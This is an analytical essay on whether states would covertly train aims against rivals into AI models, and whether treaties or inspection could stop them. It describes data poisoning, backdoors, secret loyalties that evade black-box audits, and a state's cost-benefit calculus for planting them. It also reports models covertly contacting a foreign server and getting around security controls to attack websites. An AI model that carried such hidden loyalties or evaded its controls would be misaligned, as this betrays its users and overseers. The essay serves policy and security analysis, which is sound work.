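# Would governments build aims against their rivals into AI models despite treaties?

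## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence models learn their behaviour in training, so whoever controls the training can influence what they learn. Some politicians and analysts fear that governments will use this control to train models that advance their strategy against a particular rival, that treaties will not stop them, and that nobody will be able to check, because the aim will be hidden among the billions of numbers that make up a model. Most of the argument so far concerns the United States and China. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that a company which adopts a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly "answer to Beijing". But the claim applies to any state that can train a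 capable model or pressure a company that does.

Three propositions run together here:

1. The conduct claim: governments would train AI models to advance national strategy against named rivals.
2. The treaty claim: a treaty against doing so would not prevent it.
3. The verification claim: outsiders could not find out whether a government had done it.

People often argue for more than one of these claims at once. The American analysts Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make both the conduct claim and the treaty claim when they assert that China favours international arms control on AI because Beijing "intends to cheat", while the rule of law would hold the United States to its word. An opinion piece from the broadcaster TRT Balkan makes the verification claim. It argues that nuclear treaties worked partly because warheads were large and easy to count, and that the problem of checking is "insurmountable"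 for AI.

One of the three propositions can be true while another is false, though. Governments might not build such aims into models even if nobody could check, because they would gain too little. A treaty might fail even if inspectors could catch every violation, because the violator does not mind being caught. A treaty might also hold without inspection if both sides would rather not have the weapon. The propositions are still linked through incentives, since a state that expects never to be found out risks less by cheating, and a state that cannot check on its rival has less reason to sign. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this last difficulty the assurance dilemma (how do we know that an adversary will keep its word?) and treats it as hard but solvable.

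### Weights, training and instructions

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in the formula, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, describe them as "the internal settings that shape how a model responds", which is about right. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

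Nobody types the weights in. They start out as more or less random numbers, and training adjusts them. The computer shows the model a passage with the next word covered up, the model gives its probabilities, and a training objective turns the result into a score. For a language model the usual starting objective is

L(w) = −log p(actual next word | text so far; w)

where w stands for all the weights. L is small when the model gave the right word a high probability. Calculus then tells the computer, for each weight, which way a tiny change would lower L, and the computer moves every weight a little in that direction:

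new w = old w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

with η a small step size. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later stages keep the same kind of step and change what it rewards, for instance by grading whole answers instead of single words.

A trained model's file contains its weights, with no line that states an objective such as "harm the rival". Suppose a developer adds thousands of sample programs to the training data, all written for a rival's defence ministry and each with a subtle security flaw. Each sample shifts the weights slightly, making the model more likely to write flawed code when that ministry is named. The resulting tendency is spread over many weights that also affect other behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast this with ordinary software, where developers write explicit instructions and security tools can flag a change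 to the code. They argue that poisoned training examples need not leave obvious traces in the final system.

An instruction to a finished model works differently. The company running a chatbot usually puts the same text before each user's messages, and that text could include "take our government's side in any territorial dispute". This doesn't change the weights. Anyone with access to the company's server can read the instruction, and deleting it ends its effect. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home never receives it. An aim in the weights is present in every copy, and, as the House Committee on Homeland Security points out, people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that give no hint of where it came from.

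### Four cases that get lumped together

An adversary-targeted objective is a trained-in aim that leads a model to count a named rival's loss as a gain or to treat that rival's users worse. Discussions of the subject conflate four situations, not all of which fit this definition.

The plainest case is a military system that a state openly trains against a named rival. A navy might train a model to recognise one other navy's warships and score it in simulated battles on how many it sinks. The training objective would be to inflict losses on the rival, and the navy might classify the details but would not hide the purpose. Armed forces are buying AI. Banerjee and Aarne put the potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts at $269 million in August 2022 and $4.3 billion a year later. Those totals include logistics and other non-weapons uses, so they show demand for AI but not whether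 it is aimed at a particular rival. For openly national weapons, the conduct claim is the least surprising of the three propositions, but accepting it there does not settle whether governments would build hidden aims into models.

Much of the alarm concerns a hidden function in a model that the rival adopts. For example, a state could arrange for a cheap, capable coding model to reach the market. The rival's companies would build with it, and it would write slightly weaker code whenever the surrounding files suggested a government project. Banerjee and Aarne describe nearly the same hypothetical. Testers have begun looking for this behaviour in real models. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder made an application 19% more likely to be hackable when told that the customer was a US defence contractor. The consultancy Booz Allen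 Hamilton got a similar kind of result in its own trials but said that its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

A government could also sabotage a model that its rival builds for itself. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sabotage" for attacks that make a model worse (less intelligent, say, or wasteful of computing power) and use "subversion" for attacks that make it serve the attacker. The nearest real example of sabotage is an American proposal that its proponents call defence. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models,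 CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies' suggested responses include American providers altering their answers to confirmed distillers without telling them. A Chinese model trained on altered answers would presumably be worse. Beijing called the accusations unfounded, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The agencies were advising companies on how to respond to people who take data without permission, which is quite different from a covert operation against a rival's laboratory.

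Banerjee and Aarne also describe a scenario that falls on both sides of the line. In 2028, Chinese operatives put poisoned data in public code repositories, and an American company trains a coding agent on it. The agent then inserts bugs only in American software. As in sabotage, the rival built the model, but an inspector would be looking for a hidden function.

State-directed political content is the remaining case, and the easiest to observe. Help Net Security notes that Chinese law requires developers to consider "Core Socialist Values" at every stage, from the training data to the finished model's answers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* gives an example of the effect. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence they existed. A model that the American firm CTGT had distilled from it said that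 evidence did show detention, so such content does not always survive distillation. The content clearly serves the state, but a model that gives everyone the same evasive answer is not treating a rival's users worse, so it does not count as having an adversary-targeted objective on that basis alone.

Keeping the cases apart matters because people easily use evidence for one to support another. For example, if a chatbot dodges questions about Tiananmen Square, we can infer little about whether it would weaken a contractor's code.

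### Bias, backdoor and secret loyalty

A bias is a consistent lean that shows up whatever the circumstances. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying form of subversion because this consistency lets evaluators find it by asking about sensitive topics many times. They concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like, so it is easier to measure a lean than to agree on whether it counts as bias.

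A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. The condition might be a nonsense string that nobody would type by chance, or something the model recognises, such as a federal contractor's naming style. Otherwise the model behaves normally, including during tests that don't meet the condition.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applies the newest of these terms, secret loyalty, to a model that somebody has intentionally caused to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Kwon and colleagues call that actor the principal, and an adversary state is one of their examples. A loyalty that is disclosed, such as a directive in a published specification of how the model should behave, is an overt loyalty, which they think governance, market pressure and public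 scrutiny may be able to address. A loyalty that nobody intended is an accident. They mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions, but this falls outside their own definition unless somebody planned it.

They place secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker chose to a model that continuously judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action space breadth runs from one fixed action to whatever the model thinks would help. Invented examples for a model loyal to one state and used in another:

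| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A ministry's name appears and the model inserts one known flaw | A code phrase appears and the model does whatever it judges useful to its principal |
| **Model judges the moment** | The model watches all its work for a valuable target, then inserts the same flaw | The model watches all its work for openings and picks its own means |

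The top left corner is a backdoor that serves somebody. "Backdoor" describes when a behaviour appears and "secret loyalty" describes whom it benefits, so one model can have both. Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for something like the bottom right corner. They judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it, but might soon have them. That judgement may already be going out of date. Ding and Anderson mention incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI got around security controls and attacked third-party websites. Those incidents are evidence of only one of the three capacities, agency, and are not evidence of loyalty to anyone.

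### Intentions and dispositions

"Intent in the parameters" is shorthand that misleads if taken literally. Intentions belong to ministers, officials and engineers. A model's weights produce dispositions, which are tendencies to give certain outputs for certain inputs. An inspector can observe a disposition but has to infer the intention behind it, and the same disposition may have arisen in different ways.

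An incident from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer intended a model's behaviour. The Canadian AI developer Cohere asked an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for catching malware downloads. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, the model tried to send placeholder text to a server in Beijing, although it had written in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. The test environment blocked the attempt. The behaviour looked like a backdoor, but outside researchers suggested that Alibaba had probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and that if those routinely saved files to Alibaba's own servers, the model would learn to do the same. Critics added that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it arose unprompted. Cohere's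 co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation", and the company conceded that it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or accidental.

Probability theory says what an inspector should make of such a case:

odds of design after seeing the behaviour = odds of design before × P(behaviour | design) / P(behaviour | accident)

If sloppy training is about as likely to produce the upload as a deliberate plant is, the fraction is close to 1 and the upload should barely change anyone's estimate of the odds. Behaviour that is unlikely to arise by accident, such as a flaw that appears for one country's users but not for closely matched users elsewhere, changes the odds much more. Training records do too, and they are more direct evidence of intention than any output.

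The inference can fail in the other direction too, since a government may order an aim and not get it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this problem for a benign aim. A state could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its models' specifications, but training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour the designers wanted.

A model's country of origin is also weak evidence of whose interests it favors. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with governments' votes in the United Nations General Assembly and concludes that a model's positions may differ from those of its developer's government. Even if a model were proven to have a secret loyalty, it might be loyal to someone other than a state. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from leaders inside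 AI projects, ahead of foreign adversaries.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the conduct claim would be an order, a contract or a training set from a state programme. The next best would be a hidden function in a released model that independent testers can reproduce and trace to a deliberate choice. A government's record with other technology shows some willingness, and laboratory demonstrations show only that building in such aims is feasible. If matched tests found that a model treated a rival's users the same as others, that would count against a general bias but only weakly against a backdoor, which the tests might not have triggered. Records of officials considering the idea and rejecting it would be stronger evidence against the claim. Public claims have gone well beyond the available evidence. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee, said that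 Chinese models used by American companies "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Semafor observes that no solid evidence has ever established the fear of data-stealing backdoors in Chinese models.

The treaty claim is a prediction, and the natural evidence for judging it is how states have treated comparable promises, including ones they could have broken without being seen. Dodge and Hochberg's account of Beijing's motives is worth considering, but it is an interpretation by one side's analysts and can't replace that record. If states had their own reasons to hold back, that would count against the treaty claim. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating restraint, because a rival that feels its survival threatened by American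 AI might take extreme preventive action. But a government might see that incentive and ignore it.

The verification claim is worded so absolutely that a single reliable method would refute it, at least for the models the method covers. A trial would support the claim if somebody planted a loyalty and inspectors missed it despite having the weights and the training records. Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that escape black-box auditing, meaning tests that use only inputs and outputs. This finding favours the claim, but a treaty could give inspectors much more access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though these may not include a promise about what a model is disposed to do.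 Even a perfect examination would cover only a declared model, one that the state has reported to inspectors, and the state might be running a second model at a site they don't know about.

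## How a government's aims enter a model

Companies train nearly all of the most capable models, so a state that wants to shape one usually has to work through a company. The state can control what data the company uses, specify what counts as a good answer, or refuse to license or buy a model that doesn't behave the way the government wants. Much of this happens under published rules and contracts, so it is the easiest part of the claim about government conduct to check.

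### Where a state can step in

A government's aims can first enter a model through its training data. In the longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and it picks up the slant of that text. If 10,000 documents give one country's version of a border dispute and 100 give the neighbour's, the model will assign the first version a much higher probability. This can happen without anyone writing anything false. Deleting documents also works, and censors who have spent twenty years removing pages from a country's internet have already done some of the work. But deletion is imprecise, and a developer who removes every page about a massacre may also remove names and places that are necessary for answering other questions.

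The developer then fine-tunes the model on approved answers. It collects some thousands of questions, pairs each with the answer it wants, and trains the model to give those answers a high probability. This stage uses the same arithmetic as the previous one, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. A ministry could supply some of the pairs. Models generalise from them, so a model that has learned to decline 500 questions about a banned subject will usually decline a new one. It may also decline harmless questions that sound similar.

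In reinforcement learning the developer doesn't have to supply answers at all. The model tries something (a reply, or a series of actions in a practice environment), a grader gives the attempt a reward r, and the computer adjusts the weights:

new w = old w + η × (r − average r) × (slope of log p(attempt) with respect to w)

A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores the model's attempts at a task. Training then makes attempts that score above average more likely and the others less likely. Since the model learns by trial and error, it can pick up tactics that nobody at the company or the ministry had thought of.

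A government can influence a model's weights without touching them, by setting conditions for approving or buying the model. If a company trains five versions and releases the one that passes an official's test, the official has in effect picked the weights. But the company might instead pass the same test by adding an instruction ahead of users' messages or a filter that blocks certain answers, which would leave the weights unchanged. So we can't always tell from a rule's text whether it will affect the weights.

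### What "adversary-targeted" means in numbers

An adversary-targeted objective counts a named rival's loss as a gain, and a reward can express this exactly:

r = (own gain) − β × (rival's gain)

The number β (beta) is the price the state will pay to hurt the rival, in units of its own gain per unit of the rival's loss. Suppose a model has to choose between two options:

| | Own gain | Rival's gain | r if β = 0 | r if β = 1/6 | r if β = 1 |
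|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | +4 | +3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| **Option B** | +3 | −3 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |

With β = 0, the model should pick A, which is better for its own side. It should pick B when 3 + 3β is greater than 4 − 3β, so when β is above 1/6. Moving from A to B lowers its own side's payoff by 1 and the rival's by 6, so B is worthwhile only to a state willing to give up more than a sixth of a unit to take one unit from the rival.

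If the model starts out choosing A and B equally often, the average reward is 3.5 whatever β is, and A's reward differs from it by 0.5 − 3β. When β = 0, the difference is +0.5, so the first training step makes A more likely. When β = 1, the difference is −2.5, so the first step makes A less likely and is five times as large.

When β = 0, the objective rewards a model for its own country's gain but not for any other country's loss. An objective targets an adversary only if β is above zero for a named rival and roughly zero for other countries. The same formula covers a chatbot that serves the public if "rival's gain" stands for the quality of the answers the rival's citizens get. A positive β would then reward the model for helping them less.

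A selfish model will often hurt the rival anyway, so its selfishness is easy to mistake for hostility. If we add an option C that gives us +5 and the rival −10, a model with β = 0 picks it to get the 5. An observer who saw only the −10 might conclude that somebody had trained the model to do harm. To find out, the observer needs choices like A against B, where hurting the rival lowers our own payoff.

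Even that doesn't work in a pure contest, where every gain for us is an equal loss for the rival. The rival's gain is then minus our own, so r becomes (1 + β) × own gain. Changing β only rescales r, and the best move is the same for any β of zero or more. A model trained only on simulated battles of this kind would have reason to learn the same tactics with β = 0 as with β = 1. The difference would matter if an officer later asked it about a situation where both sides could lose, such as an unidentified radar contact during a crisis. Its training would have given it no guidance on whether to count the rival's loss as a gain.

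A developer could produce this behaviour without writing the formula down, by fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of B-like choices. The model would then act as if β were positive, and β would just be the number that best fits its behaviour.

### China's content rules

China has the most detailed public system for shaping what models say. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity. A service that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

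A technical standard from 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties. A company has to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of its training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. It should not collect from a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The finished model has to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer have to include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model needs acceptable answers on these subjects and can't pass by refusing every political question. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

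These rules affect the model's weights. The data checks influence what the model learns initially, and when a company discovers illegal output, the Interim Measures call for correction through steps such as further training. Companies also use filters and standing instructions, which don't change the weights.

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that don't serve the public in mainland China, so the rules don't cover a model built for the army or one sold only abroad. But when a company publishes the weights of a model it prepared for the Chinese market, people abroad who use that model also get the approved answers.

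In terms of the formula, the rules concern only the state's own gain, as the Communist Party defines it, and not a rival's loss. The rules alone don't establish how strongly such leanings show up in tests.

### American purchase conditions

The US government doesn't approve chatbots' political content before release, and it influences that content mainly as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this transparency condition by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specification or test results, and the order tells officials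 to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. It also allows exceptions for national security systems. A vendor might therefore comply by retraining its model, which changes the weights, or by rewriting an instruction or handing over a document, which leaves them unchanged.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. He ordered officials to produce benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models, and to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Speed is another primary criterion. Hegseth wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public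 release, which leaves little time to retrain each one for military purposes first.

The benchmarks are the part most likely to affect a model's weights, because a company that wants contracts has a reason to train its models to score well on them. Much would depend on the questions, since a benchmark about engineering would be harmless, but one that graded answers on the status of Taiwan would be a way to train a government's position into a model. An "any lawful use" rule lets a soldier ask a model for more, but it doesn't make the model more likely to comply.

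### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Those terms led to a long court fight with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. The commercial version has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions, separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare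 and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. He threatened otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

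In Lin's account of the negotiations, the Pentagon asked for different contract terms, not different training. But the official justification was partly about what might be in the model's weights. Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic hostile and warned that its model was a black box that might have "hidden biases or backdoors." This is close to the verification claim, and a US official was making it about an American supplier.

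On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a deployed Claude model and can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government dropped its argument that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had not explained why testing before deployment would miss a hidden bias. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, which makes Michael's memo poor evidence that officials really feared a hidden aim.

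On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled the other way, by two votes to one, under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case deals with the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, while the law in the appeal covers "any person". The majority held that exclusion depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief for Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.) Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as a defence against "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The majority would therefore exclude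 a model for its disposition alone, while Henderson would also require a bad intention behind it.

The majority also reasoned that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards, which is right as a general point about model weights. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates.

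There was less evidence about Claude in particular. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it consisted of Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Lin describes what appears to be the same set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon answered that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this concern reasonable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing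 risks".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, Lin's injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

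Other companies had been more accommodating. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for use on the military's unclassified systems. By May the Pentagon had approved eight companies' AI for networks that handle secret and more highly classified data, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A company can lift a safeguard by switching off a filter or by supplying a version trained to refuse less, and only the second changes the model's weights. Either way, the Pentagon gets a more compliant model, but not one with its own aim against China or anyone else.

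### Training on military data

When armed forces train or fine-tune models on their own data, the weights change. At first, American language models in classified settings could read secret documents that users gave them but could not learn from them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train copies of companies' models on classified material, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with security clearance. Officials meant to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. The Pentagon was still discussing the plan when the news came out in March 2026, so the article is evidence that officials want to train models this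 way, but not that they have done so.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such a model could respond more accurately to a situation that resembles a past one the public never heard about. If the files included thousands of reports on a rival's submarines, the model would learn a great deal about those submarines. But the usual training objective, predicting the next word, rewards accuracy and has no term for the rival's losses. Knowledge of a rival makes a model more useful against it, but doesn't by itself make β positive.

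Several armed forces or their suppliers have fine-tuned language models. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model that they had adapted with about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The same year, the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a later Llama model that it had fine-tuned on military doctrine and the laws of war, and listed "understanding adversary vulnerabilities" among the possible uses. In 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. The Israeli project is the most clearly about a particular adversary, but its known purpose was to answer analysts' questions about people under surveillance.

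Ukrainian developers train drones' vision systems on footage from the front to recognize Russian vehicles. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects such footage, told Reuters in December 2024 that it held about two million hours of video. The training data includes a rival's equipment, but the vision model is trained only to label images correctly. The people who program and launch the drone decide whether it attacks what it finds.

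With reinforcement learning, developers can put the hostile aim in the reward itself. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a Heron Systems program that had learned air combat in simulation beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. Its simulated enemy had no nationality. To give it one, developers would have to change the simulator so that the enemy aircraft flew like a particular country's fighters and followed that country's doctrine. Hegseth's strategy includes Ender's Foundry, a project meant to speed up simulation so that American forces stay ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". The unclassified text names no country, but it refers to special initiatives in classified annexes.

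### The part that is already true

| Measure | What it changes | Does it reward a named rival's loss? |
|---|---|---|
| China's content rules and registration | Weights, instructions and filters | No |
| The 2025 US order on federal AI | Weights, instructions or only documents, as the vendor chooses | No |
| The Pentagon's objectivity benchmarks | Probably weights, as companies train towards the test | No |
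| "Any lawful use" terms | Permitted uses | No |
| Fine-tuning on military or classified data | Weights | Not by itself |
| Target recognition for a particular enemy | Weights | No, the people who use it supply the aim |
| Combat agents that learn in simulation | Weights | Yes, if the simulated enemy stands for a named country |

Part of the conduct claim is already true in a weak sense, and governments do little to hide it. They shape models to serve national purposes, which in China extends to the training data, and their armed forces build systems for use against particular enemies. Governments would be in breach of a ban on "training AI to advance national strategy" from the day it took effect.

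The alarming version of the claim requires a general-purpose model with a positive β for a named country, used by people who don't know that β is positive. These public rules, contracts and projects contain no request for such a model. This should lower our estimate only a little, because a government that wanted one would be very unlikely to request it in a published procurement rule.

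## What a government would gain and risk

A government that wanted a hidden aim in a widely used model would keep the order secret, so we learn little from not finding one in public rules and contracts. We can still ask whether the order would be worth giving. If officials weigh gains against costs, they will go ahead when

s × G − q × E − H − C > A

G is what the state would gain if the hidden aim worked, and s is the chance that it works. E is what the state would lose if the rival found the aim and traced it back, and q is the chance of that happening. H is the harm to the state's own users, C is what the state would spend to plant the aim, and A is what it could gain by other means, such as ordinary hacking.

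Nobody has measured these quantities, and a government would have to guess them too, but made-up numbers can show how sensitive the choice is to q. Take G = 100, s = 0.5, q = 0.2, E = 150, and H and C at 5 each. The left side comes to 10, so a government that could gain 15 by hacking would do that instead. If q falls to 0.05, the left side rises to 32.5 and the government would choose the hidden aim. So the verification claim lends some support to the conduct claim, because governments will be more tempted to use hidden aims the harder those aims are to find.

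### Reach, deniability and fear

By planting a hidden aim in a widely used AI model, a government could reach many targets at once. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with conventional espionage in a 2028 scenario, part of their threat assessment for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In the scenario, Chinese operatives have spent years breaking into American systems one at a time, and defenders often fix a flaw before the operatives can use it. Once a handful of coding agents write most American software, subverting one agent puts flaws into banks, defence contractors and government agencies together. A model that writes reports could reach just as far. If analysts at several agencies use the same model and it understates a rival's strength, they may all make the same mistake and treat their agreement as confirmation. A government can limit this risk by buying from several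 vendors, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends, because it can then compare the models' answers.

A flaw in a model would also be hard to trace to a government. Even Cohere's engineers, who could examine Alibaba's model directly, couldn't tell whether its attempted upload was deliberate. Someone who plants poisoned data on public websites can also use a false name, but a state that releases a doctored model through one of its own companies would have to say that the flaw was an accident, because everybody would know where the model came from.

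I also think the fear that a rival will act first is a weaker reason to plant hidden functions than people claim, because planting a flaw in the rival's software doesn't remove one the rival has planted in ours. Suppose planting a flaw has benefits g and drawbacks c for us, and the rival's planting does us harm l. Whatever the rival does, planting leaves us better off by g − c, because it doesn't change whether we suffer l. Fear of the rival is then a reason to check our own suppliers, but it is a reason to plant something only if it changes g or c. For example, officials might want a means of retaliation, or expect the rival to tighten its security and close off a later chance.

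Fear of a rival's AI project is a better argument for sabotage, because delaying the project does protect the state that fears it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base a theory of deterrence on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, summarise the theory as saying that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome, so states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to threaten their survival. But this sabotage need not involve a hidden aim. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes it as cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on them and their power supply.

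The strength of the fear depends partly on what the leading state does to calm it. Patell and Guest think the United States would struggle to reassure adversaries who were very confident that it would gain a decisive advantage and use it to trample them. They think adversaries are more likely to be unsure, in which case signs of restraint might be enough to keep them from attacking first.

### Banerjee and Aarne's threat assessment

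Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker: nation-states, insiders at AI companies, AI agents that have developed goals of their own, and terrorist organisations. They judge states the most likely to attack, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely. They exclude ordinary criminals because ransomware and theft pay better for less work.

They rank states as the most likely to try, for three reasons: states have strong strategic motives, they have the budgets and teams to keep up an operation against a well-defended target, and they have run similar operations before, against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. The ranking is sensible, but it only places states above terrorist groups and doesn't estimate how likely either is to try. Most of the past operations also involved breaking equipment, which is quite different from building an aim into a product that millions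 of people use.

The same assessment lists several deterrents. A state caught attacking American companies faces damage to its diplomatic relations, possible sanctions and retaliation. Even a rich state can't pursue every target, and it may not want to use one of its few zero-days (software flaws that the defenders don't know about yet) on an operation that might fail. The result is also uncertain, because attackers who put poisoned data on the public internet can't control whether it survives the developer's filters, whether the developer selects it for training, or what the model learns from it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". An insider could have more success poisoning the private data that companies use in later training, but that person could also expose the operation.

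Planting a hidden behaviour in a model may take little effort. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But that backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Helping one country against another in varied situations is a far more complicated behaviour, and Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether poisoned public data could produce it.

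Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack three things a sophisticated secret loyalty would need. The model would need enough situational awareness to tell a test from real use and work out whose computer it is running on, enough intelligence to find a harmful action that reviewers won't notice, and enough agency to carry a plan through many steps without supervision. A simple backdoor needs very little of these. Banerjee and Aarne add that an attacker might use the same methods for both, because poisoned data that gives today's model a crude bias could give a more capable model a disposition to scheme. If that's right, governments will be more tempted to plant secret loyalties as models improve, even if attackers learn nothing new.

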